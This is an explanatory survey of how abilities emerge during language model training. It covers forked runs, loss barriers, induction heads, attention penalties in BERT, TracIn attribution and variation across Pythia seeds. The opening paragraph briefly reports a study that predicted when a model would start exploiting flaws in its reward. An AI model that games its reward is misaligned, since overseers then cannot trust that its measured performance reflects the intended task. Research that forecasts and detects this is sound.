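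Barez and colleagues describe some forecasts, though most don't predict when a change will happen within a pretraining run. Snell and co-authors (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used the relationship between this shift and the amount of fine-tuning data to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Varma and co-authors used their theory of grokking to predict two new effects, including networks that return to memorising, and then observed both. In post-training, Abahana and co-authors (2026) predicted when a model would begin to exploit flaws in its reward. Their predictor had an area under the curve of 0.82, which means that 82% of the time it gave a higher risk to a case that later went wrong than to one that didn't.

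A fair test for pretraining would fix the signal and its threshold on one run, then apply them to a new run before anyone examines the later checkpoints. It would count false alarms as well as successes. The signal would also have to be more accurate than assuming that each ability appears at the same step as in the previous run. That assumption will often be right, because Van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities appear at similar steps across most Pythia seeds. An internal signal is worth measuring only if it also works when the step changes, as the step might in a run with different data or a different learning rate, or in one of the few seeds that develop unusually.

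## Testing causes and checking that findings hold for other runs and sizes

Between steps 100 and 1,000, Pythia models begin to learn grammatical gender. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models also suddenly develop a strong preference for words that refer to men in the same period. The curves for these two changes would look the same whether learning gender agreement produced the preference, both resulted from learning which words are common, or the two were unrelated.

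Coincidences like this are common in Pythia because so much changes around step 1,000, including features, output vectors, several kinds of attention head and benchmark accuracy. Warmup also ends soon afterwards in every run. Almost any two of these quantities will rise together, whether or not one affects the other. Even if one ability appears before another in every run, that doesn't show that it causes the other, since it may just be easier to learn.

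### Why removing a component is not enough

Removing a component from a finished model can't show how an ability arose. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) argue that it can also mislead about which components matter in the finished model. Suppose that early in training a head adds 5 to the score of one word, and a later layer then learns to subtract 5. The two effects cancel out, but removing only the head leaves the −5, and the predictions get worse. The head looks essential, although the model would do just as well if both were removed.

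Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a component never mattered because removing it from the finished model does no harm. The component may have been necessary for learning an ability but redundant by the end of training.

To test what induction heads do, Olsson and colleagues disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times, at many checkpoints. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared without the induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. This is strong evidence about what the heads do in those models, but it doesn't show that their formation started the change. Olsson and colleagues had no such results for their full-scale models.

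### How to fork a training run

To test what caused a change, researchers have to interfere with training itself. In a forked run, they continue training several times from one checkpoint and change a single factor in some of the continuations. For example, a forked run could test the proposal by Alastruey and colleagues that a speech translation decoder relies on the target prefix at first because its encoder isn't yet useful:

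1. **Choose a checkpoint before the change.** Update 2,000 would do, since their model trained from scratch needed about 30,000 updates to settle. Load the optimizer state as well as the weights.
2. **Change one factor.** In one branch, replace the encoder with one already trained on speech recognition. In the other, keep the original. Reset the encoder's optimizer state in both, so that the reset can't explain a difference.
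3. **Repeat over seeds.** Run each branch with several data orders, and use the same orders in both.
4. **Compare an outcome chosen in advance.** This could be the update at which the source contribution passes 50%.

Suppose the branch with the original encoder passes 50% at updates 20,000, 21,000 and 22,000, and the branch with the better encoder does so at 5,000, 5,500 and 6,000. The averages differ by 15,500 updates, while runs within a branch differ by at most 2,000, so the better encoder caused the earlier use of the source, at least from this checkpoint onwards. With one run per branch, the researcher could not tell how much of the gap was due to chance.

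Forking at several checkpoints also shows whether it matters when a change is made. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Achille and co-authors in which poor-quality data caused permanent deficits if used early in training but not if used later.

### What a loss barrier shows

Another way to compare the branches is to mix their weights. If W₁ and W₂ are the final weights of two continuations, the mixtures

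W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

form a straight line between them as α goes from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends. If the ends have errors of 8% and 10% and the error peaks at 60%, the barrier is 51 percentage points. If there is almost no barrier, the two models are linearly mode connected.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this measure to find when the random order of the data stops affecting where a run ends up. They copied image classifiers at many training steps, trained pairs of copies that differed only in data order and random image alterations, and tested 30 mixtures of each pair. They treated a barrier below 2 points as no barrier.

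In all but the smallest network, when copies split at step 0, the error along the path between their weights rose to the level of random guessing. The error barely rose if the copies split later. For this, the split had to come after 1.5% to 3% of training for two networks on small images and after 16% to 20% for two larger ones.

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced this result by itself. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the two networks trained on smaller images, but trained every copy for a full-length run after the split and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were practically the same.

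It is tempting to read a barrier as proof that two models work differently, but a tiny network shows why it isn't. Let the output be

ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x).

The network computes the absolute value of x with weights (1, −1) and also with (−1, 1), because the second setting only swaps the two neurons. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, so every output is zero. Researchers therefore need to match up the neurons of runs with different initial weights before comparing the runs. Lubana and co-authors, whose work Barez and colleagues cover, conjecture that if a barrier remains between two models after this matching, the models must use different mechanisms.

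The absence of a barrier is no proof of sameness either. Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" from the score

w₁ × (number of the subject) + w₂ × (number of the nearest noun).

A model with weights (1, 0) makes the verb agree with the subject, and one with weights (0, 1) makes it agree with the nearest noun. In "The keys are", the subject is the nearest noun, so both models and every mixture of them give the same answer. A test set of such sentences would show no barrier. The models would give different answers after "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular. Measuring the barrier is a useful first comparison, but the test text has to include cases where the suspected mechanisms give different answers.

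### Letting one layer do the work of two

Olsson and colleagues tested the role of induction heads by making them easier to form. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. For an induction head to work in the "Dursleys" example, the key at "leys" must contain information about the "urs" before it. A one-layer model has no earlier layer to supply that information.

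The researchers built the missing information into the keys. For the token at position j, each head used

new key = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. Suppose a query for "urs" scores 1 against a key for "urs" and 0 against any other. If s is 0.2, the first "leys" scores 0.8, because most of its key comes from the "urs" before it. The first "urs" itself scores only 0.2. The head attends mainly to "leys" and can copy it, without help from another layer.

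With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The timing helps rule out the possibility that induction heads are only one of several major contributors. If they were, we would expect part of the improvement to come earlier and the rest to come at the usual time.

Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as moderate for small models and weak for large ones, which seems right. The new keys give every head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a head could use those pairs for something other than induction. The removal experiments reduce this worry for small models by showing that ordinary induction heads account for most of the effect. In large models, induction heads may be enough to start in-context learning, but other mechanisms could take over later.

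Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified Transformer on a minimal task. They found that movement along just three directions in its weight space accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should quadruple that time. Researchers could test this prediction in ordinary language models by changing only the context length.

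### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues instead prevented a structure from forming in BERT, an encoder-only model. They targeted the heads that link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. These heads normally form between steps 20,000 and 30,000, during a steep fall in the loss.

To control the links, the researchers ran an automatic parser over the Wikipedia part of the training text and added a term to the loss:

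loss = usual loss + λ × (sum of γ over grammatically linked pairs)

Here γ is the highest attention weight between the two words of a pair. A positive λ penalises such attention, and a negative one rewards it. With λ at 0.001, for example, ten pairs with weights of 0.8 add 0.008. Each version had three seeds, and these are the averages after 100,000 steps:

| Grammatical attention | Loss | General language tasks | Grammar benchmark |
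|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

This attention structure clearly helps models develop grammatical abilities, but Chen and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that it is necessary. In the benchmark, the model chooses the better of two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. The penalised models scored 17 percentage points above guessing, compared with 24 for the normal models. Most of the average ability therefore developed without the structure, though some complex constructions may depend on it entirely. Chen and colleagues also note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it loses.

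Besides removing grammar, the penalty discouraged the model from using nearby words in general, because grammatically related words are often close together. A version that penalised attention between equally close but unrelated words would show how much of the damage came from this side effect.

Rewarding grammatical attention left the model's grammar benchmark score unchanged and made the model much worse overall. The amount of this attention also didn't predict grammatical ability across ordinary runs with different seeds. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model needs only a certain minimum, which would explain both results if all the ordinary runs exceeded it.

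Their best evidence comes from varying when the penalty ended. When they lifted it after 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than in normal training, and the model was slightly better at step 100,000, though this lead faded with longer training. Lifting it around step 6,000, during another sudden improvement in the penalised models, gave the worst results. When they kept the penalty even longer, grammatical attention never rose sharply. Whether the penalty helped or harmed therefore depended on when it ended, which no experiment on the finished model could have shown.

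### Tracing a prediction to its training data

The causes of an ability also lie in the text. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, estimates how much one training example changed the loss on one test example. An update on a training example with gradient g(train) moves the weights by −η g(train), where η is the learning rate. The test loss therefore falls by about η g(test) · g(train). TracIn adds this up over saved checkpoints t:

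influence = Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(test) · gₜ(train)

A positive total means that the example helped. For a model with two weights and two checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Test gradient | Training gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Late | 0.05 | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | 0.05 × −2 = −0.1 |

The total is 0.4, but the separate contributions are more interesting for a study of learning because they show that the example helped early on and did slight harm later.

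As *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains, this sum assumes that the model processes each training example once between every two consecutive checkpoints. This is true of a translation system with one checkpoint per epoch, but not of a language model trained in a single pass, which sees each passage in only one interval. If the model saw the example above just after the late checkpoint, the example's actual effect was about −0.1, and the early contribution describes an update that never happened. Researchers who know the data order can keep only the term that applies.

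The formula also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. Language models learn from large batches, and their optimizers rescale the gradients. The formula tends to give too much credit to unusual examples with very large gradients.

On a large corpus, the main obstacle is the amount of computation. Pythia trained on 143,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 146 million sequences. Computing a gradient for every sequence takes roughly as much work at each checkpoint as the original training run. Storing the gradients is also impractical. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, each gradient takes up 13.8 GB at 2 bytes per number, so the whole corpus would need about 2 million terabytes.

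Pruthi and colleagues reduce the work by using a few checkpoints and selected layers. Barez and colleagues describe a related method, TRAK, which compresses the gradients by random projection. A researcher can also pick a few thousand candidate passages with a text search first, but the search may miss the ones that matter. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. Another gradient-based method identified passages that a search for matching words would have missed, in which English sentences about a singer's career were each followed by a rough Chinese version.

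All these scores estimate what a change in the data would do. Retraining without the passages checks these estimates directly. Datamodels, which Barez and colleagues also cover, do this systematically by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a regression that gives each example a weight. This takes too many runs to be practical for a large language model.

### Changing what the model reads

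Removing a whole category of text takes far fewer training runs. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to dangerous biological knowledge out of a pretraining corpus and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. According to Barez and colleagues, the filtered models did not acquire the knowledge, and even adversarial fine-tuning did not easily bring it out. Methods that try to erase such knowledge after training may only suppress it.

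This is good evidence that the knowledge came from the filtered text. It doesn't identify which documents mattered or which components would have stored their content. Filtering can also change the size and mixture of the corpus, so the best comparison is with a model trained after removing an equal amount of unrelated text instead.

Barez and colleagues report that Rathi and Radford filtered out single tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. The method became more effective as model size increased over a hundredfold range.

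Borkar and co-authors found that deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorise more of what remained. Adding one person's information increased memorisation of other people's about 7.5 times. Whether a model memorises a passage depends partly on similar passages, so an experiment that removes one topic should also test related topics.

Snell and colleagues also made a controlled data change when they trained encoder-decoder models on permutation data to block attention learning. Small artificial corpora like theirs make it easier to change one statistic without changing the others.

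### Fifty Pythia runs

A cause established in one run may not operate in another. Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the results can't separate their effects.

Average behaviour was very stable. Accuracy followed similar curves across seeds, as did probe results for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment. The probe curves also had nearly the same shape at every model size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

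Individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally likely answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two runs can therefore have the same accuracy but give different answers to more than a third of the questions. A finding about one sentence may not hold for another seed, even though a finding about average accuracy is likely to.

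Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model stood out, with sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues also used Hu and colleagues' method to divide each run into hidden states. Nearly all runs passed through the states in sequence, but these two returned to earlier ones. They missed a normal transition in which the overall size of the weights falls. Instead, the singular values of their weight matrices (how strongly each matrix stretches different directions) became more varied, then abruptly less varied as accuracy dropped.

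Only two of the 50 runs were unusual, but both were among the ten runs of the largest size. With so few runs, the true rate at that size could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. This suite cannot show whether instability becomes more common in models with billions of parameters, which are also the most expensive to train twice.

Agreement across seeds also can't identify the cause of an event, because all 50 runs had the same corpus and learning-rate schedule. For example, the directions found by the probes rotated fastest around the end of warmup, then more slowly as the learning rate fell. Researchers have to vary the schedule to find out whether it sets this timing.

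### The same algorithm in different heads

Another kind of replication tests whether an explanation of a model at one checkpoint still holds at the next. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted all the others.

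In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The finished 160-million-parameter model does this in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass on this information, which steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

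Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in all the models that learned the task, during or just before the rise in performance. But the heads that performed a given role changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one after 30 billion. In another task, the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. There, a head in layer 5 supplied the next item in a sequence for most of training. Near the end it lost this role just as a head in layer 11 took it on, and performance hardly changed.

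Tigges and colleagues tested whether the three steps persisted through these changes by measuring each step's share of the relevant effect. For example, if disabling the inhibition heads reduces the name movers' contribution by 1.4, and disabling all the heads before the name movers reduces it by 2.0, the share is 70%. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

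This is good evidence that the algorithm lasted, but it doesn't prove that the model used nothing else. The researchers counted a head only if it scored at least 10% on a test for the behaviour they expected, so a new kind of head would only lower the share. With a share of 50%, new kinds of head could account for much of the rest. Larger models also used a type of head that the smallest circuit lacked.

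Researchers who follow a model through training need to search for the function again at every checkpoint. A researcher who tracked only head 6 in layer 4 would have concluded that the model lost the mechanism after 30 billion tokens. A head's function can also change. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt in which induction heads turned into heads that represent the task shown in the prompt.

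The similar timing across sizes is harder to interpret. Tigges and colleagues think models learn common patterns first, which could explain the timing because every Pythia model learned from the same text. But the models also shared a training set-up, which could have contributed. The study covered only one model family and tasks easy enough for small models. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned the "John and Mary" task more slowly than medium-sized ones, so bigger models don't always learn sooner.

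### Toy models and encoder-decoder models

Several of the most precise methods have so far worked only on toy models. They include the local learning coefficient for single attention heads, the experiments in which Singh and colleagues supplied finished parts of an induction head, and the theory by Muşat and colleagues. POLCA has gone only slightly further. The small scale lets researchers control or calculate almost everything, but it also makes it uncertain how much carries over to larger models.

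The work on mode connectivity used realistic networks, but they were image classifiers. The work with altered keys and the studies of Pythia used decoder-only models, and the work with the attention penalty used an encoder-only model. None of these experiments included a model with cross-attention.

The fall, rise and plateau in source contribution is the best-replicated result on encoder-decoder models. Alastruey and colleagues reproduced Voita and colleagues' finding with a different method and added interventions, but Tourni and Wijaya mostly confirmed only the early fall.

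Pythia is stable across seeds, but encoder-decoder translation models may not be. When Snell and colleagues trained encoder-decoder models to copy permutations, whether a run learned the task at all depended on the seed. A translation corpus provides much more signal for learning attention, so the seed may matter less, but training with a second and third seed is still the easiest way to find out whether an event in one translation run is typical.
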